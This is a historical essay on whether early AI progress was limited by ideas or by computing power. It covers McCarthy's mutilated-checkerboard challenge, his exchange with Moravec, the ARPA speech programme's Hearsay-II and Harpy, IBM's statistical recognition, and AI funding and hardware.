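A program given only the rules can try arrangements one by one. There are 108 places to put a domino on the mutilated board, and about 10²⁷ ways to choose 31 of them. A better program always fills the first empty square, working from left to right and top to bottom. The domino covering that square must extend right or down, so the program has at most two choices at each step and at most 2³¹, or about two billion, sequences of 31 dominoes to try. On a 20 × 20 board the limit rises to 2¹⁹⁹, or about 8 × 10⁵⁹. If the work doubled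 with every domino, a machine a million times faster could place only 20 more dominoes in the same time, just enough to move from an 8 × 8 board to a 10 × 10 one.

Anyone who thinks about the colours can prove without search that dominoes cannot cover the mutilated board. The two removed corners are opposite and so have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. The same argument works for every larger board with an even number of squares along each side.

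McCarthy (1964), in *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures*, posed the puzzle as a challenge to writers of theorem provers. He stated it in 15 logical sentences, numbering the rows and columns and describing how a domino can join a square to its neighbour, without mentioning colour. He could not see how the counting argument would guide any of the proof methods of the time, and he predicted that the problem would be very difficult for them. McCarthy (2001), in *The Mutilated Checkerboard in Set Theory*, wrote out the short proof in the language of set theory and remarked that no system he knew of would accept it.

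His prediction has held up well. Heule, Kiesl and Biere reported in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* that theorists have since proved that every resolution proof for these boards is exponentially long. A 2018 competition tested standard logic programs on boards from 15 × 15 to 20 × 20. Despite half a century of improvement in hardware, none solved the two largest within the 5,000-second limit.

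Heule and colleagues then solved much larger boards with a new argument that does not use colours. If two horizontal dominoes lie one directly above the other, two vertical dominoes would cover the same four squares. A program can therefore ignore every arrangement that contains the horizontal pair, because if any of them covered the board, one with the vertical pair would too. With this rule and a similar one for groups of three dominoes, the team produced a proof for a 50 × 50 board in about a second. This strongly supports McCarthy's view that the right idea matters more than speed. But the team noticed the argument while studying proofs that one of their programs had generated, so computing power helped them find the idea.

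An ordinary programming technique can also solve the original 8 × 8 board. The program goes through the board square by square and remembers only which squares along the edge of the finished part a domino already covers. The edge has at most 2⁸, or 256, patterns, so across 64 squares there are at most 16,384 cases. At 1,000 instructions per case, a KA10 would finish in under a minute. The puzzle is a good argument against blind search, but at this size a modest improvement in the search is enough to solve it without using the colours.

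Newell and Simon used the puzzle to show the value of changing the representation, then asked whether doing so avoids search or only moves it from possible solutions to possible representations, which they called "largely unexplored territory". In 1980 Newell complained that his colleagues gave representation a somewhat magical role, and that nobody had stated the problem of finding a good one in a form that a program could tackle. If finding a representation is itself a large search, a field short of ideas may also be short of the computing power to look for them. The puzzle is also unusual. Researchers liked it because it has a one-line solution, and nobody had found a comparably short solution to a problem such as recognising a chair.

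### McCarthy's belief that computers were fast enough

Moravec remembered that McCarthy, his adviser, wrote in many essays that existing computers were sufficient for human-level AI. McCarthy thought the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. He held this view for decades, writing in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the computers of 30 years earlier had been "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". In 1977 the fastest PDP-10 executed about 1.8 million instructions per second.

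McCarthy argued that programs had plenty of speed and memory, and that their abilities depended on which mental mechanisms their designers understood. Programs had some abilities that children develop only in their teens, yet lacked some that two-year-olds have. This fits Moravec's view as well as McCarthy's, because two-year-olds are good at seeing and moving, which by Moravec's estimates take far more computing than the school subjects that teenagers learn.

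McCarthy also claimed that whenever a computer needs a lot of computation to match people at a task, its designers do not understand how to do the task efficiently. He applied this to chess programs, which had reached grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". No success of brute force could count against his claim, because he would treat it as further evidence of missing ideas. The claim also assumes that people do these tasks with little computation, which Moravec's estimates contradict.

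McCarthy's belief is easiest to defend for reasoning. Moravec granted in *Ripples and Puddles* that the sufficiency of existing hardware "can seem plausible for reasoning", but called the idea preposterous for the senses. His figures for the eye, a million pixels and ten images a second, support that judgment. At that rate, a KL10 could execute less than a fifth of an instruction per pixel. Packing six pixels into each word of memory would have allowed about one instruction per word, enough to fetch the picture but not to process it. No discovery about programming could have overcome this limit unless the program could safely ignore most of the picture.

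### The comments on Moravec's memo

McCarthy (1976) responded to Moravec's memo in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, dated 29 May 1976, seventeen days after the memo. He began by doubting Moravec's conclusions. He saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He also thought that the computers of the time, if programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision".

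He next conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the million-fold increase in power that Moravec proposed. This is consistent with the rest of his view, because even if an existing computer might be able to run an intelligent program that nobody yet knows how to write, a faster computer might still be the quickest way to learn how to write it. In practice the concession gave Moravec much of what he wanted, because a laboratory choosing its equipment needs to know which path is shortest. But the comments contain no estimate of how much computation intelligence requires, and no suggestion that anybody should make one.

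McCarthy also rejected part of the argument from evolution. Moravec had taken the presence of nerve nets in nearly all animals as a sign that they work well. McCarthy replied that evolution cannot reach every possible design, so the animals we know are a poor guide to what an engineer could build. He added that for most of evolution's two billion years, organisms had apparently remained very simple. This may help Moravec more than it hurts him, because if clever animals evolved from simple ones in only a small part of that time, intelligence may not be very hard to design once the simpler parts exist.

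McCarthy objected most sharply to Moravec's statement that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. He called it "simply false" and used Moravec's own figures to propose a test. By those figures, a KA10 needed 160 seconds for each simple operation on a million-pixel picture, so it could do all 1,000 operations in about 44 hours. The newer KL-10 was about five times as fast and would need just under nine hours.

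He remarked that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and that anyone who knew how to make a computer see by brute force should be able to demonstrate it on a single picture overnight.

This argument is strong because a slow machine delays a known method but does not prevent anyone from showing that it works. Lack of memory would not have been much of an excuse either. At six bits per pixel, the picture takes up six million bits, and Moravec gave the speed of the laboratory's disc channel as 6.4 million bits per second. Reading and writing the picture for each of the 1,000 operations would have added only about half an hour.

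Moravec could not have passed the test because he had only estimated the number of operations at 1,000 and did not know what they were. McCarthy was right that there was no known brute-force method for vision that needed only a faster machine. At least for vision, some of the ideas were missing.

### How many pictures it takes to find a method

The best reply to McCarthy is that developing a vision program requires processing many pictures. Moravec had found with his robot vehicle that testing a single change can take tens of pictures, and a program that learns from examples needs even more runs. The table gives the time for each job at McCarthy's rate.

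| Job | KA10 | KL-10 | A million times faster than a KL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process one picture | 44 hours | 9 hours | 0.03 seconds |
| Test one change on 20 pictures | 37 days | 7 days | 0.6 seconds |
| Learn from a million pictures | 5,000 years | 1,000 years | 9 hours |

With a KL-10 to themselves, researchers could test about 50 changes a year. At 32,000 seconds per picture, learning from a million pictures would take about a thousand years. At ten images a second, a child sees a million images in 28 hours.

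So a computer fast enough to demonstrate a finished method may be far too slow for finding it. McCarthy believed that existing computers were sufficient to run the finished program. Even if he was right, the laboratory might have needed a much faster machine to develop it, a possibility consistent with his remark about the shortest path.

In the memo, Moravec had already argued for more trial and error, and he ended by calling for "a stronger experimental base" in AI. He wondered where space travel would be if Goddard and von Braun had looked for universal laws of rocket construction before trying to build anything. But he did not propose learning from a million pictures, and that version of the reply relies heavily on hindsight. The pictures alone would have taken up six trillion bits, far more than a laboratory could then store.

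Experiments also teach little if nobody knows what to look for. Marr described how Azriel Rosenfeld, a pioneer of computer vision, would try a new trick for finding edges on some images and observe the result. This work produced interesting ideas, but Marr thought it was less useful than it could have been, because researchers rarely compared methods and nobody had stated precisely what the methods were supposed to find. A faster computer would have sped up comparisons, but somebody would still have had to decide what counted as a good result.

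The case for experiment was weaker still for abstract reasoning. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that progress had followed computer speed in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they thought computing power limited progress there, and had chosen fields where they thought the limit was knowledge. Hanson asked what reason there was to think they were wrong about their own fields.

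Moravec replied that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". He argued that most human intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as a vast store of knowledge. He may have been right, but he gave no example of a reasoning program that had improved on a faster machine.

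When Hanson pressed him, Moravec agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received computers capable of 100 trillion operations per second. He also calculated that dismissing 990 of every 1,000 researchers and spending the savings on computers would give the remaining ten adequate hardware only six years sooner. He doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time.

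## Speech recognition: a direct contest between knowledge and computation

Speech was one of the fields where Hanson saw progress follow computer speed, and even Goldstein and Papert had wanted faster machines for it. Between 1971 and 1976 ARPA paid several laboratories to build programs that understood speech, with the same targets and deadline. Two of the programs, Hearsay-II and Harpy, came from Carnegie Mellon and used the same vocabulary, grammar and test recordings. Hearsay-II combined many separate bodies of knowledge and chose carefully what to work on next. Harpy ran one simple search through a network containing every sentence it could recognise. Harpy won clearly. The comparison was the closest the period came to an experiment on whether computation can replace hand-built knowledge, but the result is hard to interpret because Harpy also needed less computing than its rivals.

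### What ARPA asked for

At a meeting in November 1975, William Woods of the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) recalled how the programme had started. According to Science Applications Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975), ARPA had asked a group of experts for a system within three years that could handle 10,000 words, any number of speakers and noisy input in real time. After a couple of days, the experts said this was impossible, but that a 1,000-word system in five years had a good chance of success.

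The group, chaired by Allen Newell, set its targets in 1971, and *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) lists them. By 1976 a system should accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room. It could rely on a "highly artificial syntax" and a narrow task. Its semantic error rate should be below 10 percent, so a misheard word did not count as an error if the system still understood the request.

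The experts also limited computing to "a few times real time" on a machine that executed 100 million instructions per second. Raj Reddy, who led the speech group at Carnegie Mellon, took this to mean about 300 million instructions for each second of speech in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* (1977). A KA10 at Carnegie Mellon would have needed 13 minutes to execute that many. Newell and his colleagues had therefore planned for a computer about 260 times as fast as those in most AI laboratories. In this field, at least, leading AI researchers did estimate how much computing they would need.

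They also had evidence that a recogniser needs knowledge of language. Woods described experiments in which people tried to read spectrograms, pictures of how the energy in a sound is spread over different frequencies. From the picture alone, they got about a quarter of the speech sounds wrong, even though they could name several possibilities when unsure. In a second experiment, a computer listed the words that fitted their partial readings, and they used their own sense of what made a meaningful sentence. They identified 96 percent of the words, and most of their errors were confusions between "a" and "the". But the experiments did not show how a program should store and apply its knowledge of language, and Hearsay-II and Harpy did this differently.

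Besides Carnegie Mellon, the groups building complete systems were BBN, the System Development Corporation (SDC) and the Stanford Research Institute. *Speech Understanding Systems*, a BBN progress report to ARPA, lists one of the company's contracts at $1,041,261, slightly more than the price of four KL10 processors.

### How Hearsay-II worked

Hearsay-II answered questions about a collection of abstracts of AI papers. Its designers divided their knowledge of speech among separate programs called knowledge sources, one for syllables, another for grammar, and so on. These programs communicated only through the "blackboard", a shared store of hypotheses about what the speaker had said. Each program had a condition and an action. When a new hypothesis met the condition, the action joined a queue, and a scheduler ran whichever waiting action it rated most useful.

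Erman and colleagues followed the program through one question, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which took 2.25 seconds to say. In outline:

1. One knowledge source cut the sound into short segments and rated how well each matched 98 types of speech sound.
2. Another grouped the segments into syllables, usually with three to eight candidates for each.
3. Another looked up words that contained those syllables. It typically proposed about 50 of the 1,011 words in the vocabulary at each position.
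4. Others joined neighbouring words into short sequences and checked the best of these against the grammar.
5. The program extended the most promising sequences in both directions. It predicted every word that the grammar allowed next, compared each with the sound, and added the ones that fitted.
6. It stopped when no rival was worth extending, and turned the winning sentence into a database query.

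Near the end, the rivals still included sentences that began "Are Reddy and" and "Are Reddy or".

The program's third step proposed only about three-quarters of the words people had spoken, and on average it ranked the right word between fourth and fifth among some 20 competitors. Later steps had to use the grammar to recover the missing words.

In one test, the system got 29 percent of sentences wrong when its scheduler chose each action carefully. When it ran every available action in turn, it got 48 percent wrong and took more than twice as much processing time.

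### How Harpy worked

Harpy grew out of a comparison between two earlier Carnegie Mellon programs. Hearsay-I, the forerunner of Hearsay-II, used separate knowledge sources and followed its best guess first. Dragon, by the graduate student James Baker, put all its knowledge into one network and searched the whole network. By Reddy's figures, Hearsay-I got 69 percent of sentences wrong over a range of tasks and Dragon got 51 percent wrong, but Dragon was five to ten times slower. Bruce Lowerre analysed which design choices mattered. In his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), he combined Dragon's network with a search that followed only the best few paths.

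Most of the work took place before anyone spoke, when a compiler turned a grammar into a network of words in which every route from start to finish was an allowed sentence. Erman and colleagues reproduced a small grammar that allows six sentences, including "please help me" and "please show us everything". In its network, all six routes begin with "please" and then split between "help" and "show". The compiler next replaced each word with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations, and adjusted the places where words met, because speakers run neighbouring sounds together. For the 1,011-word task, the finished network had 15,000 nodes, each standing for a speech sound.

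To recognise a sentence, Harpy looked for the route that best matched the recording, one segment of sound at a time:

1. Extend every surviving route to the nodes that can come next.
2. Score how well each new node matches the segment, and add this to the route's total.
3. If several routes have reached the same node, keep only the best one.
4. Drop any route whose total is too far behind the leader's.

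The third step avoids the combinatorial explosion. If a route could branch two ways at each of 60 segments, there would be about 10¹⁸ routes. But two routes that have reached the same node can continue in exactly the same ways, so the worse one can never become the better one, and the program can discard it. It therefore never keeps more than 15,000 routes, one per node, and the work grows only in proportion to the length of the sentence. This technique, dynamic programming, also allowed Dragon to search its whole network.

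The fourth step, now called beam search, made Harpy much faster than Dragon but risked discarding the right answer. Harpy kept few other routes when one was far ahead, and many when the sound was unclear. It usually compared each segment with only about 3 percent of the nodes, or some 450.

### The results of 1976

The table gives the official results from the end of the programme, as Erman and colleagues reproduced them. The branching factor is the average number of words the grammar allows next. Hearsay-II has two entries in some columns because its developers tested it with two grammars.

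| Program | Vocabulary | Branching factor | Test | Semantic error | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 1,011 | 33 | 184 sentences, 5 speakers | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 1,011 | 33 and 46 | 22 sentences, 1 speaker | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM (BBN) | 1,097 | 196 | 124 sentences, 3 speakers | 56% | 500 |
| SDC's system | 1,000 | 105 | 54 sentences, 1 speaker | 76% | 92 |

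The Stanford Research Institute's program is missing because it ran only with a simulated word recogniser. BBN and SDC allowed much freer grammars, so their high error rates do not show that their methods were worse.

Harpy and Hearsay-II are directly comparable, although Hearsay-II's 9 percent is two sentences out of 22. Reddy reported 16 percent for Hearsay-II on about 100 sentences with the simpler grammar. Harpy was the only program that clearly met the targets, and it used less than a tenth of the computing the planners had allowed.

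Harpy's 28 million instructions exclude the computation needed to build its network, which took 13 hours on a KL10, or about 84 billion instructions at that machine's average speed. If the 184 test sentences averaged 2.6 seconds each, as in one of Hearsay-II's tests, building the network took about six times as much computation as recognising them all. Harpy would have had to process about 25 minutes of speech before its total computation fell below Hearsay-II's. This is a good trade for a program in regular use, but Harpy needed little computation to run partly because much of the work had been done in advance.

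### Did Harpy win by computation?

Erman and colleagues had built Hearsay-II, and Reddy, one of them, had also worked on Harpy. They gave three main reasons for Harpy's greater accuracy, one of which supports the case for computation. Each step of Harpy's search took so little computation that it could keep following a route even after several sounds had matched badly. Hearsay-II had to drop its weaker hypotheses sooner, so it was more likely to discard the right one. The earlier contest between Dragon and Hearsay-I also supports this reason, because Dragon searched every route and made fewer mistakes.

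On this reading, many simple steps beat fewer well-chosen ones. Hearsay-II's scheduler was good at picking the next action, but picking took time, and so did passing every result through the blackboard. This counts against the belief that intelligence consists mostly of avoiding search.

Harpy's win is much weaker evidence about raw computing power, because Harpy executed a third as many instructions as Hearsay-II. A direct test would have let Hearsay-II use all 300 million instructions the targets allowed, to see whether its errors fell, but the published comparison gives only one speed for each program. Someone who agreed with McCarthy could even have cited Harpy as evidence for his view, since a better method on a PDP-10 had done what the planners thought would need ten times as much computing.

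Still, Harpy needed more than a minute on a KA10 to recognise each second of speech, and about 16 seconds on a KL10. Reddy reported that a colleague, Oleinick, had a version running faster than real time on several tasks on C.mmp, Carnegie Mellon's experimental multiprocessor. More hardware made Harpy fast enough to answer at once, at least on those tasks.

Slow machines also affected the contest in the way Moravec had described for his robot. Another of the three reasons was that Harpy had been debugged and tuned far more than the other systems, partly because each test took less computer time. By the figures in the table, running 184 sentences of average length on a KA10 would take about 10 hours with Harpy, 30 hours with Hearsay-II and a week with HWIM. Harpy's designers had also settled its structure earlier, whereas Hearsay-II went through a massive redesign shortly before the deadline,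 so faster testing explains only part of the difference in tuning.

### Or by compiled knowledge and a narrow grammar?

The remaining reason was knowledge, as Harpy had better rules for how sounds change where one word meets the next. Erman and colleagues called this an accident of the two programs' histories, since nothing prevented Hearsay-II from using the same rules.

People had written Harpy's grammar, pronunciations and rules for joining words. Hearsay-II used the same grammar and the same method of dividing the sound into segments. The contest therefore compared two ways of using roughly the same hand-built knowledge, and neither program showed that computation could succeed without that knowledge.

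The narrow grammar did a great deal of the work. An experiment with Hearsay-II on 34 sentences shows how much:

| Vocabulary | Grammar | Semantic error | Relative processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 words | Tight | 5.9% | 1.0 |
| 1,011 words | Tight | 11.8% | 2.0 |
| 250 words | Loose | 20.6% | 2.7 |

Loosening the grammar did more harm than quadrupling the vocabulary. These percentages represent two, four and seven sentences, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain, but their direction fits the other results.

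The branching factor, the average number of words possible at each position in a sentence, made the task look harder than it was. Frederick Jelinek, who led IBM's speech group, called it a "false measure" in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009). Suppose a seven-word sentence has 292 possible words at one position, perhaps because an author's name goes there, and two at each of the other six. The branching factor is about 43, but there are only 292 × 2⁶ = 18,688 possible sentences, as many as if every position had about four choices. Jelinek's group introduced a better measure, perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average uncertainty per word in bits. If all the sentences in this example are equally likely, the perplexity is about four.

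The knowledge reading is therefore the more accurate account of Harpy, and it explains why the program worked at all on such a slow machine. But compiling the knowledge also meant that programmers no longer had to design a good strategy for applying each piece of it, as they did in Hearsay-II, because Harpy applied all of it with the same simple search. People still had to supply the facts by hand, but computation had replaced the hand-built control of the search.

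### From Dragon to IBM

The statistical researchers then replaced some of the facts as well. Baker's thesis, *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* (1975), had described the approach, which treated speech as a hidden Markov process. In a Markov process, a system moves from state to state, and the probability of each move depends only on the present state. Here the states are positions in the pronunciation of a sentence, and each state produces various sounds with various probabilities. The states are hidden because a recogniser receives only the sounds, and it has to work out which sequence of states most probably produced them.

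Harpy kept Dragon's network but dropped the probabilities of moving between states, which IBM's speech group kept. The group began work in 1972 and had started its own statistical research before Baker arrived. Saras Institute, a history project on speech technology, dates his years there from 1974 to 1979. Jelinek recalled that IBM took up the research because it worried that computers would become so powerful that customers would stop needing better ones, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use up "lots of computing cycles".

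Jelinek was an information theorist, and he treated the speaker's words as a message sent through a noisy channel. If *A* is the recorded sound, the program should choose the word sequence *W* that makes

*P*(*A* | *W*) × *P*(*W*)

as large as possible. The first factor is the probability that somebody saying *W* would produce this sound. The second is the probability that anybody would say *W* in the first place. Suppose a vowel is unclear, and "till" would produce the recorded sound with probability 0.3 and "tell" with probability 0.2. If the words before it make "tell" ten times as likely, with a probability of 0.05 against 0.005, the products are 0.010 for "tell" and 0.0015 for "till". The program chooses "tell".

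All these probabilities have to come from somewhere. For the sounds, the group computed them from recordings of known sentences:

1. Start with rough values for every probability.
2. Use them to calculate how likely each state is to have produced each piece of the recording.
3. Count how often each state produces each sound and leads to each other state, weighting the counts by those likelihoods, and turn the counts into new probabilities.
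4. Repeat until the values settle.

The method uses data and processor time in place of a specialist's time. No expert has to describe how a vowel sounds, but the computer has to go through all the recordings repeatedly.

To model word sequences, the group first used an artificial grammar. In about 1978 it moved to sentences from IBM's own correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Stan Petrick, a linguist on the team, had offered to "make a little grammar", but never did. At the suggestion of the computer designer John Cocke, the group instead estimated the probability of each word from the two words before it. If "as soon" occurs 200 times in a collection of text and "as" follows it 190 times, the estimate is 0.95.

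A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion three-word sequences. Most never occur in any collection of text, so a simple count would give them a probability of zero. The group therefore took a weighted average of three frequencies: how often the word follows the previous two, how often it follows the previous one, and how often it occurs at all. This model of English is crude and contains no nouns, verbs or meanings, but a computer can build it for any kind of text without a linguist's help.

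KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program* reports IBM results, taken from a later talk by Jelinek, that separate the contributions of expertise and data. The recogniser was 35 percent accurate with phonetic spellings and an expert's estimates of the probabilities, 75 percent accurate with phonetic spellings and probabilities computed from data, and 43 percent accurate with ordinary spellings and computed probabilities. It therefore did better with data and no phonetics than with phonetics and an expert's estimates, but far better with both data and phonetics. The talk gave few details of the test, so the exact figures need caution. If they are roughly right, they are better evidence than Harpy that computation could replace part of what experts supplied.

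IBM needed a lot of computing for this. By 1984, the group had its 5,000-word recogniser, Tangora, running in essentially real time on several connected array processors, which are fast machines for arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Users still had to pause between words, unlike users of Harpy. In 1988, *Acoustic Markov Models Used in the Tangora Speech Recognition*, by Bahl, Brown and colleagues, described a 20,000-word version that needed only about 20 minutes of speech from each new user.

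### Why Harpy's win changed so little

Reddy wrote in 1977 that speech was one of the few areas of AI where adding knowledge had demonstrably made a system both faster and more accurate. He did not think computation had beaten knowledge, and a reader who already believed in the knowledge principle could take the whole programme as support for it.

Hearsay-II also interested AI researchers more than Harpy did, despite its lower score. Its blackboard was a general way to combine different kinds of expertise, and researchers adapted it to interpret images, plan errands and work out the structure of proteins. Feigenbaum's group used it for acoustic signals. Erman and colleagues predicted that knowledge-based programs would increasingly use it as a model. They called Harpy's structure excellent for tasks with a "highly constrained and simply structured language", but expected it to have trouble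 with tasks that required more complicated knowledge.

Their doubts were reasonable. Every kind of knowledge had to fit into the network, which grew very large as the language became richer, and ordinary conversation does not follow a list of allowed sentences. They also noted that memory and processing were getting cheaper, which would make larger networks practical, but they did not estimate how much larger.

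The statistical approach met a different objection. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Reddy, Baker and Xuedong Huang recalled that linguists knew no finite network could represent a natural language. AI experts doubted that anything as simple as a Markov process could capture the higher levels of knowledge, which people in the early 1970s had expected to need breakthroughs in AI. The linguists were right, but a recogniser can use a false model of language if the model usually ranks the right sentence first. Testing this on a large scale took recordings and computer time, and few AI laboratories had enough of either.

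ARPA did not fund a direct successor. Its programme manager, Major Carlstrom, told the November 1975 meeting that funding had reached "a very strained point" and that ARPA would find it hard to continue at the same level. He said this ten months before the final demonstrations, so Harpy's result cannot have caused the funding shortage, and it did not end the shortage either. According to KubeDojo, large-scale American government funding for speech resumed only in the mid-1980s. IBM's group, which had never depended on ARPA, continued its work in the meantime.

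## Funding, equipment and publication

IBM's speech group had the computers to run programs that were far too slow for practical use. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American government support for computing, describes a program by James and Janet Baker that took about an hour of a large IBM computer's time to recognise one sentence. The Bakers had earlier moved to Carnegie Mellon partly because Rockefeller University, where they were graduate students, had no suitable computer. The ideas people could try depended partly on their equipment, and most AI laboratories worked for decades on machines of about the same speed.

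### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec (1998) estimated that computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. In *The big freeze*, a chart with a short caption, he attributed this to a fall in funding and the need to spread the money over more machines. Laboratories therefore used the falling price of computing to buy cheaper computers instead of faster ones.

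A machine's speed is its price multiplied by the computing each dollar buys. If computing becomes ten times cheaper and a laboratory spends a tenth as much on each machine, the new machine is as fast as the old one. The table lists Moravec's prices beside figures from Bell and colleagues for the first two machines and from Nordhaus for the rest. Nordhaus used an index of computer power, converted here to MIPS by counting a KA10 as 0.38 MIPS.

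| Period | Typical machine | Price according to Moravec | Price and speed in the other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-6 | $10 million, or "a few million" | $120,000 for the processor, 0.25 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | $150,000 to $250,000 for the processor, 0.38 to 1.8 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | $125,000 for a 1986 model, about 5 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | $10,000, about 1.2 MIPS |
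| 1990 | Personal computer | $1,000 | $500 for a 1986 model, about 0.3 MIPS |

The figures for the 1980s agree fairly well, but Moravec's price for a 1960s computer, $10 million in one account and a few million in another, looks much too high. He also put a complete KA10 system at about half a million dollars when new, a little over three times the price of its processor. At the same ratio, a complete PDP-6 would have cost about $400,000. According to the National Research Council, MIT's Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, so a $10 million computer would have taken 13 years of its AI spending. AI researchers may have had some time on such machines, but their laboratories can't have bought many.

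The standstill in computing power did occur from the late 1960s onwards. Between the KA10 of 1967 and the Sun-3 of 1986, the price of a typical machine fell 50-fold, from $500,000 to $10,000, while computing per dollar rose about 160-fold by Nordhaus's index. Nearly all of that gain went into lower prices, so the Sun-3 was only about three times as fast as the KA10.

The improvement was larger for individual researchers who no longer had to share a machine. Moravec estimated that time-sharing left each PDP-10 user with about a tenth of the machine's power. By that estimate, a researcher who moved from a shared KA10 to her own Sun-3 had about 30 times as much computing power during working hours, though the gain was much smaller for someone who had used the KA10 at three in the morning. Even a 30-fold gain over 19 years was far smaller than the millionfold gap that Moravec estimated.

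His first explanation, falling budgets, is only partly right. The National Research Council found that ARPA's funding for AI at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not fall much in the 1970s. Total federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, yet the typical machine still got cheaper. The growth of the field explains more. Membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI section rose nearly sixfold between 1969 and 1978, according to Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, and many of the newcomers worked at places that had never had a large ARPA contract. A VAX or a workstation gave most of them more computing power than they would otherwise have had.

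### What the standstill kept out of sight

A researcher who started on a KA10 in 1967 and was using a Sun-3 in 1986 would have had a machine only three times as fast. If her program searched a tree with 30 choices at each step, that speedup would have taken it about a third of a level deeper. Nearly all the improvement in her programs would have come from better programming. She could reasonably have concluded that ideas mattered and machines did not, although her experience covered only a threefold change in speed. Nobody surveyed researchers at the time, so this account of what they learned from their work is an inference, but it does not assume that they were foolish or dishonest.

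A researcher could find out more by leaving a program running, as Lenat did with Eurisko. Running overnight for twelve hours gave a program that normally ran for seven minutes about a hundred times as much computation, but this was a slow way to compare versions.

The other way was to use one of the largest scientific computers, which cost around $10 million each. A single laboratory could not afford one, but its sponsor, ARPA, could. ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to its speech programme alone, enough to buy one of these computers with $5 million left over. But buying one would have left much less for the salaries of the people who wrote the programs, and ARPA had no experimental evidence that this was a good trade.

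Chess programmers did get to use the fastest machines, because computer companies liked the publicity. Moravec listed IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel among the sponsors. He thought oil exploration and intelligence gathering were also exceptions, because their results were valuable enough to pay for large computers, but much of that work was secret, so few academic researchers could learn from it.

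Moravec wrote that researchers had spent entire careers on 1-MIPS machines "mainly from necessity, but partly from habit", and partly from a lingering opinion that the early machines should have been powerful enough. If he was right about that opinion, it was partly self-reinforcing, because a laboratory that expected little from a faster computer would spend its money on something else and not learn whether the computer would have helped.

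### ARPA's money and its conditions

The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. ARPA's support was far larger, and Newell later wrote that nothing like it "had been in our wildest imaginings". Haigh describes ARPA's dealings with the few laboratories it favoured as informal, with no competitive review or commitment to deliver anything specific. J. C. R. Licklider, the first director of ARPA's computing office, had been on the MIT faculty. He gave the university a great deal of money and later returned to run the project he had funded.

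ARPA's funding system paid for computers. In 1965 the agency increased Stanford's allocation, which let the university upgrade its equipment and start five large AI projects. But the system also let a handful of laboratory directors, most of whom favoured symbolic AI, largely decide what AI research was done in the United States. Students who disagreed with their director about hardware had few other places to request a computer.

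Funding terms became stricter from 1969. Lawrence Roberts, the new director of ARPA's computing office, gave AI its own budget line, and researchers had to write more interim reports and show more tangible results. In the same year Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to research with a "direct and apparent" military use. Haigh dates a restriction aimed specifically at ARPA to 1973.

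Lighthill's report may have added to the pressure. The National Research Council says the report led the Defense Department to set up a panel on ARPA's AI programme, which raised some of the same questions. ARPA, by then called DARPA, later moved money from robotics to work with a definite mission. The Stanford Research Institute, which had built a mobile robot called Shakey, suffered most. Haigh is more cautious about Lighthill's influence abroad, and points out that American science policy was changing anyway.

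Robots have to see, and the shortage of computing power was most obvious in vision. By cutting robotics, DARPA reduced the number of people who ran into that shortage every day, while programs like Mycin, which needed very little computing, met the demand for useful results. DARPA's managers wanted applications, and none of the evidence suggests that they intended any effect the cuts may have had on opinion about hardware.

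The pressure for applications grew in the 1980s, along with the budget. DARPA planned to spend $1 billion over ten years on its Strategic Computing programme, with about 60 percent going to industry. Applied work's share of federal AI funding rose from 58 percent in 1984 to 69 percent in 1988. Unlike most earlier AI programmes, Strategic Computing made faster computers, including parallel ones, an explicit goal.

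### A PDP-10 for Edinburgh

The University of Edinburgh says it set up an Experimental Programming Unit under Donald Michie in January 1965 and a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in October 1966. Michie's group wanted a PDP-10, the machine that the Americans had, and an overview published with the report by Lighthill and colleagues mentions pressure from Edinburgh to buy one.

The Science Research Council was Britain's main source of money for this work. Lighthill explained that the Council had asked for a general view of AI because it was receiving more and more applications for support. Haigh, however, says the purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. In either case, Michie was asking for an expensive computer while the Council was deciding whether to fund AI at all.

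The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes Donald Michie's published reply to Lighthill as an impassioned defence of the Edinburgh work that also argued for enough funding to give Britain adequate hardware. His colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill, so the Science Research Council received two very different recommendations from the same university. Longuet-Higgins valued AI as a way to understand the brain, not as a field of its own, and used his reply to propose the name "cognitive science" for that kind of research.

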